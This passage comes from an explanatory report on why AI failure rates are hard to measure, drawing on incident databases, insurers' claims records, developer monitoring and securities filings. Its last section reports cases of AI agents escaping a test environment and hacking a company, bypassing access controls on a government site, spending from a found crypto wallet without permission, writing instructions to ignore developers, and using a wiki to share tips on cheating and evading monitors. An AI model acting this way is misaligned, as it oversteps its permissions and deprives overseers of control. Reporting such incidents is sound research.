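McGregor also co-authored three attempts to combine public incident reports with estimates of exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows from epidemiology, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. Its model adjusts incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and, where necessary, media attention. It then assigns each month to a phase, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" or "endemic".

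The researchers calculated an incident rate for driverless cars from 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the autonomous miles that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat while incidents per million miles declined, though the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

California also requires companies testing driverless cars to report collisions, so the researchers could check the media-based database against a much fuller record. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, many presumably too minor to make the news. The correlation between the two series was 0.12. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.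 Driverless cars attract a lot of press attention, so media-based databases may track incidents involving other kinds of AI even less accurately.

Because nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, the researchers used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code, as a proxy. They counted the "stars" that users give programs to bookmark them, and halved the weight of each star every two years. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake". After these adjustments, incidents rose to a persistently higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The rise remained when they varied their assumptions.

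But a star does not show that anyone used the program, let alone how often, so the researchers warn that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use. They also overrode their six-phase rules, which classified the recent period as "endemic and mitigated". They called it "endemic and unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level. They conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the model as one input.

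Mengesha and colleagues estimate trends in harm and exposure separately, then compare them. Their main example is how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, far too few to measure something that happens in private conversations. The researchers therefore relied on figures published by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT: the share of weekly users whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%), and how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind.

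| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Implied failure rate | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of harmful responses grew. The levels are very uncertain because the calculation assumes other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. It may also overstate the failure rate if the difficult conversations OpenAI assessed were harder than typical ones. After accounting for uncertainty, the researchers' model gave a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the trends were too unclear to classify. The estimate was possible mainly because a developer chose to publish some data on its own failures.

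### The incident-to-usage index

Appendix 1 of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts a broader measure, an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It compares how fast incidents and use grew between 2023 and 2025, but does not estimate an absolute failure rate. The lead author works for an insurer of AI agents, which has a commercial interest in whether the technology is becoming insurable.

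The incident index averages four series:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits involving such systems
- OpenAI's published figures on content moderation and reports of child sexual exploitation
- Anthropic's published figures on banned accounts and the same kind of reports

The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts double because the other series mostly reflect consumer use. The index averages the series after scaling each to equal 1 in its starting year, normally 2023.

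By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use apparently fell by about 80%. The researchers repeated the calculation, leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the exception, they removed both the lawsuits and the AI Incident Database, leaving only company disclosures with patchy data for 2023.

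This test shows that the result does not depend on any one series, but it cannot correct a bias that most of the series share. The ratio would also fall by 80% if the share of failures that became visible dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level, which may be possible. The researchers suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, because individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine.

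The company figures have a different problem, because better monitoring leads to more banned accounts and removed content. Many of these actions also prevent harm, so the index mixes harms with near misses and attempted misuse. In the only comparison that used one company's data for both parts of the ratio, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation figures per message fell by only about 12%.

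The researchers call their finding "directional but not definitive". They warn that three yearly data points cannot establish a statistical trend, and that the index measures neither the absolute level of risk nor how losses are distributed. An insurer could not use the index to price a policy. Even if the ratio fell by 80%, total losses could have grown, because usage grew so much and a few failures may have become more expensive.

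### What the records can support

Incident databases are most useful as collections of examples, which can reveal gaps in testing even without a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures in which there was no attacker, such as an agent running destructive commands by mistake, and 87 of them caused actual harm. A developer that used only InjecAgent would miss this category.

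The records can also give early warning, since one well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. But warnings can sound more precise than they are. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud in a blog post as "a default business model". Four days later, in a headline, the *Guardian* called the finding a study and said such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

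The registry can't be used to calculate how often failures happen, because it has no measure of exposure. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved actual harm. That share rises to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are excluded.

Comparing vendors by their number of records is even riskier. Kumar and colleagues point out that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in the registry. A buyer who chose the vendor with the fewest records might be choosing the one that discloses least.

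## Why have insurers not pooled data on AI losses?

Most insurers have no usable records of AI claims or of their clients' exposure to AI risk, and those building such records have reasons not to share them. In established lines such as car insurance, insurers keep records of claims, which show how often something went wrong and what it cost, and they measure exposure so they can charge each client for the risk it brings. They can calculate a failure rate from these records with little extra work, which is why they seem well placed to supply the failure rates that public incident databases lack.

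### From claims to a premium

To set a premium, an insurer first divides the cost of past claims by exposure. In the invented example from the first section, that came to 10 cents a use, or $100,000 a year for a client with a million uses. If expenses and profit make up 35% of each premium, the insurer charges $100,000 divided by 0.65, or about $154,000.

That price is for an insurer that trusts its failure rate. An insurer that suspects the true rate could be twice as high might add $50,000 for uncertainty, which raises the premium to about $231,000. A rival with better data can offer $154,000 and take the client. An insurer that guesses too low attracts the clients whom better-informed rivals have turned away. Either mistake is expensive, so insurers should be willing to pay for a reliable rate.

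Demand for cover also seems strong. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600 people who help choose corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against the risks of generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey may overstate demand, since respondents didn't have to act on their answers and the publisher, the Geneva Association, is an insurance industry think tank. Still, a lack of interested customers probably isn't what holds insurers back.

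### What insurers' records leave out

In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, asked its members for opinions about AI losses because the market had no underwriting or claims data on them. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. The association cautioned that the answers were "informed by views and opinions rather than data in most cases", as quoted by the US think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Underwriters often could not tell whether a client used AI, and they collected little information about how much clients used it.

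Insurers lack data on how much their clients use AI, as well as on the losses it causes. They can set a premium from a client's revenue or headcount, but neither tracks AI use closely. A law firm might increase its use tenfold in a year while its revenue barely changes. For this reason, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends basing premiums partly on usage. It also reports anecdotal evidence that a company's use tends to jump when it moves from a pilot to full production.

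AI claims are hard to count because most of the cover is silent, meaning that a policy covers AI risk without naming or pricing it. According to the same report, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. If an accountant passes on bad tax advice from an AI tool, the insurer may pay the client's claim and file it as ordinary professional negligence. Professional indemnity covers this kind of mistake, and it is the type of insurance where an AI failure looks most like a human one. Cueto's *Underwriters weigh AI loss scenarios in new study* reports that the Lloyd's respondents gave it the highest potential impact of the four types of insurance in the published results.

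Insurers could recover some of the missing count of AI losses by having a language model search old claim files for signs of AI, since language models are good at turning unstructured text into structured data. But the search would miss any loss where the file didn't record the AI tool, and no search could establish how many times clients used AI without trouble.

Researchers who want to price the risk of AI agents have no systematic claims history to work from, so *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses assumed loss scenarios. It uses records of cyberattacks and software failures to check whether the assumed costs are plausible, but not to estimate how often agents fail.

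### The insurability test

Missing data is only one reason AI is hard to insure. Jia and colleagues assessed generative AI against nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how large the worst one could be, how large the average one is, how often they happen, and how much more the client knows than the insurer. Two concern the market: whether premiums are adequate and whether limits on cover are acceptable. The last two are whether insuring the risk is consistent with public policy and with the law.

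Generative AI did worst on the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the gap in knowledge between client and insurer. Loss frequency, the criterion closest to a failure rate, was not among the three, though CSIS's summary of the test includes it in one passage and lists the average loss instead in another. Jia and colleagues found frequency hard to estimate because data are scarce and uses of AI vary so much, but they expect enough losses in the medium term to estimate it.

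They call the assessment inherently subjective, and it rests on judgement about each criterion rather than on measured losses. If it is roughly right, though, a shared failure rate would help insurers less than one might think. It would not limit the size of the worst loss, and insurers could not use it to tell whether a particular client had switched off its safeguards after buying the policy, or had bought the policy because it already knew its system was unreliable.

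### How exclusions end the record

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI-related losses from their policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. In April 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the US market, introduced a generative-AI exclusion for general liability policies that took effect on January 1, 2026, and by July it was drafting others for AI agents.

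Insurers do not have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, obtained one and said it had no current plans to use it. The approval rate therefore does not show how many businesses have lost cover. CSIS expects the next round of renewals to show this more clearly.

An insurer that excludes AI losses also stops learning about them. A client who knows the policy excludes AI has little reason to report an AI failure. If the client reports it anyway, the insurer can refuse the claim without establishing what the failure cost. A sub-limit is a milder alternative that covers AI losses but caps the payment. If three clients lose $100,000, $400,000 and $3 million under policies with a $250,000 cap, the insurer pays $600,000 in total, an average of $200,000, while the average loss is about $1.2 million. The insurer may record the full losses, but it has little reason to verify them.

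| How the policy treats AI | What the insurer's records are likely to show |
|---|---|
| Silent coverage | Claims and payments, mostly without any mention of AI |
| Sub-limit | AI claims, with payments that stop at the cap |
| Exclusion | Few AI claims, and no reliable cost for those the insurer refuses |
| Explicit AI cover | AI claims and their cost, plus the amount of use if the insurer asks for it |

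Broadly worded exclusions may also distort the records that remain. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a policyholder who wants the insurer to pay has a reason to describe an AI failure as human error. A person suing the policyholder also has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, because mentioning it could prevent the insurer from paying.

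Exclusions can also lead to better data eventually. If businesses that lose silent coverage buy explicit AI policies instead, their insurers can label each claim from the start. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls exclusions a healthy correction for other reasons: they help keep existing types of insurance from collapsing, and they give clients less scope to take risks at the insurer's expense. It also warns that exclusions leave customers unprotected until replacements arrive. Those replacements are still small, with the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client, according to CSIS.

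The largest developers may bypass outside insurers for much of their risk. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, far less than the claims against it. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. A captive would have excellent loss records, but the developer would own those records.

### What specialist insurers collect instead

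A few insurers already sell explicit AI cover, using other evidence in place of a long claims history. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018, under which it agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the client and pays if the system falls short. Its experts examine the system beforehand, and the error rate helps set the price. This is a failure rate, errors divided by outputs, but it describes only one client's system doing one task. Armilla AI, which sells cover backed by Lloyd's syndicates, also insures against models that underperform, so it too needs some agreed measure of performance.

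Other insurers examine how clients govern their AI or track lawsuits. Underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about a client's AI governance before they offer cover. Testudo, which launched a product in January 2026 for companies that use generative AI, pays when a client is sued and compiles records of lawsuits. By its figures, the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. A cumulative count can only rise, and this one does not account for growth in the use of generative AI over the same period.

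The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents for up to $50 million per client. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which it led, recommends technical tests, audits against published standards and red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave). It also proposes that insurers obtain usage data from the companies that supply the models. This would give insurers the denominator for failure rates directly, much as some car insurers get mileage from a device in the vehicle.

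Some of this information is public. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has reported Testudo's lawsuit totals, and AIUC has published its incident-to-usage index and the method behind it, but neither includes the insurer's own claims. None of these specialists appears to have published claims matched to usage or joined rivals in a pool. Their clients are also a narrow group. The insurer AXA XL, for instance, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT, so its claims will provide little information about most deployers.

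### Whether tests can replace loss history

Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, thinks complaints about missing loss data are overdone. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout points out that every new risk starts without a history, and that insurers can test a live AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear power plant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* goes further and proposes using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" in pricing.

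Gallagher Re argues that the usual AI benchmarks don't measure what insurers need to know. Benchmarks score a model on fixed tasks under controlled conditions. An insurer needs to know how models fail, how often, and whether many clients' systems could fail together, says Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, in Rosanes (2026), *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Developers also train models with the benchmarks in mind, which can inflate the scores. Some of the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are available only to vetted organisations, so most independent evaluators cannot test them.

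A test can give a misleading error rate even if nobody games it. Suppose a chatbot gets 0.2% of routine questions wrong and 5% of unusual ones. A test with equal numbers of each finds an error rate of 2.6%. If only 2% of customers' questions are unusual, the rate in use is about 0.3%, roughly a ninth of the test result. An insurer could correct for this if it knew the mix of questions customers ask, but it would have to get that from the client's logs.

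It would still not have a rate of claims:

expected claims = uses × error rate in use × share of errors that lead to a claim

Tests help an insurer estimate only the second term, the error rate. The third term, the share of errors that lead to a claim, depends on whether staff catch the error, whether the customer relies on it and whether anyone sues. An insurer can learn that share only by following real cases. At a 0.3% error rate, a million uses produce about 3,000 errors. If one error in 1,000 leads to a claim, the insurer faces about three claims. If one in 100 does, it faces about thirty and should charge ten times as much for the same test score.

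Shared failures are a separate problem. If an insurer has 1,000 clients that each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, it expects to pay $10 million whether or not the losses are connected. If the losses are independent, payments will rarely exceed $20 million. If every client runs the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Testing each client's system separately would give the same 1% in both cases, though the insurer needs far more capital in the second. The concern is realistic because, by *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s count, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

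The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Red-teaming is not a benchmark, and Gallagher Re wants tests that use realistic inputs and hostile conditions and that continue as models change. Introducing its report, Pocock calls robust evaluation a critical foundation for the AI insurance market. Good tests can probably rank two similar systems and support a cautious first price. But insurers can't tell how many claims to expect at a given score until somebody has compared scores with claims across many clients. An insurer with 20 clients has too few claims to make that comparison alone, so tests make shared claims data more useful.

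Both sides have money at stake. AIUC has little loss history of its own, so it would gain if the market accepted test results in place of the decades of claims data that large insurers hold. Gallagher Re arranges reinsurance, works with Testudo and has named AI liability as the next major growth area. It would benefit if insurers needed more sophisticated advice about models.

### Permission to share and reasons not to

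Antitrust law does not easily explain why American insurers have mostly chosen not to pool data on AI losses. It normally makes rivals wary of exchanging commercial information, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves the regulation of insurance largely to the states and exempts much of the business from federal antitrust law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that antitrust is therefore no barrier to pooling claims data in the United States. The exemption does not protect boycotts, however, and the report still describes antitrust as an obstacle to agreeing on policy wording or on minimum requirements for clients.

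The report attributes the lack of pooling to competition. In a new type of insurance, the first company that can price a risk nobody else understands may earn unusually high returns, and sharing its claims data would help rivals catch up. The insurer with the best data therefore gains least from joining a pool. This problem is worse for AI because so few insurers have any labelled claims. A company with 50 good records may be ahead of the market, even though 50 claims are far too few to set a credible rate.

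Competition is probably only part of the explanation. A large insurer with thousands of silent AI claims would have to identify them before contributing them, and pay for that work without knowing whether other insurers would do the same. Insurers also worry about lawsuits against their clients. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) warn in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data if claimants could obtain it and use it in court. A promise from rivals not to exploit the data would not remove that worry.

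### Data that ages quickly

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers should hoard less data on AI losses than they did on cyber losses. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so claims data soon covers systems that few people still use. If an insurer's private records lose their value within months, it gives up little by sharing them.

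But the same ageing makes the records less valuable to everyone else. In the earlier example, private records were worth $4 million a year to one insurer, while the pool was worth $3 million to each of ten insurers and cost $12 million to run. If rapid change cuts all the benefits by two-thirds, the private records are worth only about $1.3 million, so insurers have less reason to hoard them. But the pool is then worth $1 million to each member, or $10 million in total, which is less than it costs to run, so insurers have no reason to build it.

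Rapid change in AI models makes a single insurer's claims record less useful, but it does less harm to a pooled record because a pool can gather more claims before they go out of date. Suppose each of ten insurers sees 110 AI claims a year and the main models change every six months. Alone, an insurer collects about 55 claims on each generation of models. By the square-root rule that actuaries use, it can give its own experience a weight of only 23%. Together, the ten collect about 550 claims and can give them a weight of 71%.

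That advantage depends on how quickly the pool gets its data. Many lawsuits end months or years after the incident, often in private settlements, so a pool that waited for final costs would produce accurate rates for models no longer in use. Instead, the pool would have to collect early notices of claims, and perhaps near misses, and correct them later. Data on the cost of claims stays useful longer than data on their frequency, since a wrongful-death case against next year's chatbot will probably cost about as much as one against this year's. But insurers can already estimate those costs from their ordinary business.

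The report adds that AI data are less sensitive than cyber data, because a hallucination rate neither helps an attacker nor identifies anybody. This is true of aggregate figures, but clients may still resist sharing data because the underlying logs can contain personal conversations and a high hallucination rate is embarrassing.

### The cyber insurance precedent

Cyber insurance, the usual comparison in this debate, shows how long insurers can sell a product without pooling what they learn from it. The first cyber policies, sold in the late 1990s, had narrow cover and low limits.

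In 2002 hackers broke into a California state data centre and took information about thousands of state employees. Later that year California passed the first US law requiring companies to notify people whose personal information had been stolen. Because of notification laws, people learned that they had been harmed, and many sued. Companies then wanted insurance against the lawsuits. By 2015 the average breached company was spending $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifications, according to a Ponemon Institute study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite.

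The laws also gave insurers data on breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that most early cyber policies covered only data breaches, because these were the only incidents that companies had to report. Companies had no general duty to report ransomware, espionage or attacks that knocked a website offline, and most did not disclose them, to protect their reputations.

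In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked, then offer discounts to clients who adopted them. Insurers did accumulate claims, but each kept its own, and the records were often poor. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that could establish whether a client used encryption but not whether the client had set it up properly. After a claim, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the findings were used against the client. As a result, insurers could learn little from their own losses.

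Most cyber insurers set premiums by clients' revenue and industry. This worked well enough until 2019 and 2020, when ransomware claims rose far faster than insurers had predicted. Insurers then doubled or tripled premiums for many clients.

In 2021, more than two decades after the first cyber policies, several major insurers formed CyberAcuView to combine their data and give members an analysis of the results. This shows that competing insurers can create such a body, but it is much less clear what CyberAcuView has achieved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends it as a model for AI but does not credit it with any particular improvement in prices or security. CSIS, writing five years after CyberAcuView was founded, still says that cyber insurers never pooled incident data systematically. Because CyberAcuView serves its members, it also does little for researchers or the public. In 2022,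 Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents, which suggests that the government did not think the industry had solved the problem.

Cyber insurers have improved in other ways. Many now scan clients' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on which protections to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. Their business is also profitable. Trout notes that total payouts are well under control relative to premiums, though most insurers cannot price individual clients accurately.

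An insurer can make money without an accurate estimate of how often AI systems fail if it charges enough on average, limits each payout, excludes the worst disasters and raises prices after a bad year. Clients and the public would benefit from a more accurate estimate, but the insurer may not need one badly enough to pay for it.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, expect AI insurers to set prices by a client's size and sector, as cyber insurers did, which would give clients little reason to invest in safety. They accept that insurers may build reliable models for visible and frequent harms, such as driverless car crashes. For most failures of chatbots and AI agents, they want governments to require reporting now rather than wait another twenty years for the private sector.

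Trout replies that insurers can reduce harm even with crude prices. Premiums that rise with the scale of a client's activity make expansion more expensive, and an insurer that covers many companies has a reason to fund safety research that no single company would pay for. In an earlier article, Trout argues that this works best for catastrophic risks and proposes making developers buy cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. A single insurer for the biggest developers would also hold all their loss records, but it would focus on disasters rather than the everyday failures that most deployers need to count.

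Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, express the most confidence in the insurance market. They predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover AI without naming it and explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They value the US cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives about $16 billion for the whole world, so at least one figure is probably wrong, but the market is substantial by either estimate.

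Sharkey and Abraham could be right about growth even if that growth produces no shared data. Cyber insurance grew for two decades while insurers kept their records separate, and its success may have reduced the pressure to combine them. On the narrower question of who will produce failure rates, the evidence favours Schwarcz and Wolff. The clearest improvement in cyber data came from the notification laws, while insurers started their own pool late and it has produced few public results.

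Trout does not really dispute this. He calls shared incident data critical and supports laws that require transparency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says some compulsory disclosure will probably be necessary, because developers will not volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations. Its contributors include employees of insurers, brokers and AI developers, though it notes that they do not necessarily endorse every claim. Trout says he completed the research behind his own articles before joining AIUC, and that AIUC did not fund it. AIUC does have an interest in mandatory disclosure, because a young insurer with few claims would gain a great deal from failure data that other companies were legally required to supply.

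## What do AI companies and their customers know, and what do they publish?

Much of the data that insurers lack already exists, but different companies hold different parts of it. Developers know how much people use their models and which conversations get flagged, but they often don't learn whether anyone came to harm. Deployers see the harm, but only in their own deployments. Neither group publishes much, and what they publish rarely includes how much the models were used.

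### What each party can see

A developer that runs its own model can record every request, the model's answer and the version that produced it. For an AI agent, the log may also include every action the agent took and the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Public databases usually lack these details because they depend on voluntary reports and the logs can be sensitive, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains.

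Developers also search their logs for problems. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that checks whether agents are following users' instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. The system can stop a conversation. A flag means only that somebody should review what the agent did, and the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

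The number of flags therefore differs from the number of failures. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 flags, 300 of them are real failures, and the monitor catches 60% of all failures. The true number of failures is 300 / 0.6, or 500. Staff can find the 300 by reviewing the flags. To find the 60%, they must also check a sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag, which takes much longer because nearly all of those contain no failures.

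User complaints would not reveal every failure. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to examine conversations in which the user's mood worsens. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, but some of the problems the judges found seemed imperceptible to users. Even when the judges find a problem, the developer learns only what the model did. It may see that a chatbot gave bad tax advice without learning whether the user followed it and paid a penalty.

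The deployer is more likely to know what happened next, and it may also know why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that gives generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking up a customer's orders. The developer might see only a vague answer, while the deployer could find the cause in its own systems. Other causes lie in training, which deployers cannot inspect. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, even OpenAI could explain it only tentatively, suggesting that several changes that each looked beneficial had combined badly.

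### What it takes to join the records

In an invented example, forty hospitals each use the same AI tool 25,000 times a year to draft medical notes, and errors in the notes harm 60 patients in total. Each hospital sees one or two cases, too few to reveal a pattern. The developer knows that the tool ran a million times, 800,000 times on an old version of the model and 200,000 times on a new one, but it doesn't know about the patients. Together, the hospitals and the developer could calculate that the tool harmed 60 patients per million uses, and compare the rates for the two versions.

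If the hospitals report their totals, the developer can calculate an overall rate of 6 harms per 100,000 uses. To compare the versions, someone must match each harm to the log of the request that led to it. If the old version caused 20 of the harms and the new version 40, their rates are 2.5 and 20 per 100,000 uses, so the new version causes harm eight times as often per use.

Nobody has to share a patient's record to calculate the overall rate, so privacy is less of an obstacle than it first appears. But the counts of harms and uses must come from the same hospitals. If only half the hospitals report harms and the developer still divides by all one million uses, the tool will look twice as safe as it is.

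Matching individual cases is harder. The hospital's file and the developer's log may both contain medical details, so privacy law may restrict what the hospital and the developer can send each other. Business customers often want a developer to delete their data quickly or use it only to provide the service, and a confidentiality clause in the contract may stop either side from giving records to an outside body. If a harm takes a year to surface and the developer deletes its logs after a month, nobody can match the harm to a log.

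*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep specified information and give it to investigators on request. This would help explain individual accidents. A failure rate also requires a count of the uses that went well, so a company that kept records only after something went wrong couldn't calculate one. Keeping monthly totals of uses by model version and type of task would solve this with little risk to privacy, since the totals need not contain any conversations.

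### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish filings that describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings mention the kinds of harm that AI systems later cause.

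They collected 9,001 incidents, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and relevant passages from the filings into 24 types of risk. The main model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on a sample of 100 passages, where 1 is perfect agreement.

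For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings from before and after the event:

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents in November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already mentioned in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

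Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 67% of system failures (including errors, unreliable performance and security weaknesses), but for 2% of social harms (such as disinformation, mass surveillance and concentration of power). The gap was still 52 percentage points among the 13 companies involved in both kinds of incident, so it does not arise simply because different companies cause different harms.

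Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mostly disclose harms that could cost them money. A person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy may be able to sue or complain to a regulator, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. Fraud partly supports this explanation. In 42% of fraud incidents, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Many of these incidents involved scams that other people ran on the company's platform, and the victims can rarely recover their losses from the platform. But the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what the harms cost them, so some companies may have left out risks that did threaten their finances.

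Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. They also usually said no more about a risk after it had caused harm than before. In 746 of the 845 cases where the company had disclosed the risk type both before and after the harm, it either left the passage unchanged or made edits that added nothing about that risk.

Disclosure has become more common, though not necessarily more informative. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Much of the added disclosure may be boilerplate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on cybersecurity, which found that companies' warnings predicted later breaches less well after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include warnings whatever their exposure. In the AI study, almost half of the valid matches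 rest on a general sentence about all of a company's AI.

The 50% figure also depends on how finely the researchers divide risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share falls to 42%, and if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure, it falls to 26%. A stricter comparison of the wording would raise the share. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and the databases favour cases that the English-language press covered. The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was involved in more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

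These percentages measure how often companies warned investors about a type of harm that occurred, rather than how often AI systems failed. Companies can give such a warning without disclosing how many failures there were or how much people used the system.

### Voluntary reports of agent misbehaviour

OpenAI has disclosed more than securities law requires. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then set up a public page listing cases in which its models disobeyed instructions or took actions their developers had not authorised. The page listed 19 cases by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent got around access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet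 online, questioned whether it had permission to use it, and made a payment anyway.

Most of the 19 date from May and June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. The company has since extended its monitoring to all the traffic from training and evaluating its models. The wider monitoring should reveal more failures, so a longer list next year would not by itself show that the models had become worse.

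Readers also can't turn the list into a rate without knowing how many times the agents ran. In one case, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore its developers. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, but it doesn't give the total number of summaries. That count would be alarming out of 100 summaries but much less so out of 100 million.

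OpenAI could probably supply a total for its internal agents. AINews describes a system that reviews the full record of each agent session and gives it a severity rating within 30 minutes of the session ending. A company with such records could publish the number of serious failures per million sessions and an estimate of how many the monitor misses. OpenAI's rate would cover only its own staff's use of agents, though, and customers may use agents for quite different work.

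The rule for choosing which cases to publish matters as much as the denominator. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. OpenAI had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already.

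That is a sensible rule for teaching researchers about new kinds of failure, but it makes counting failures impossible. If a company publishes only the first example of each kind, a failure that happens once and one that happens every day both appear as a single case.

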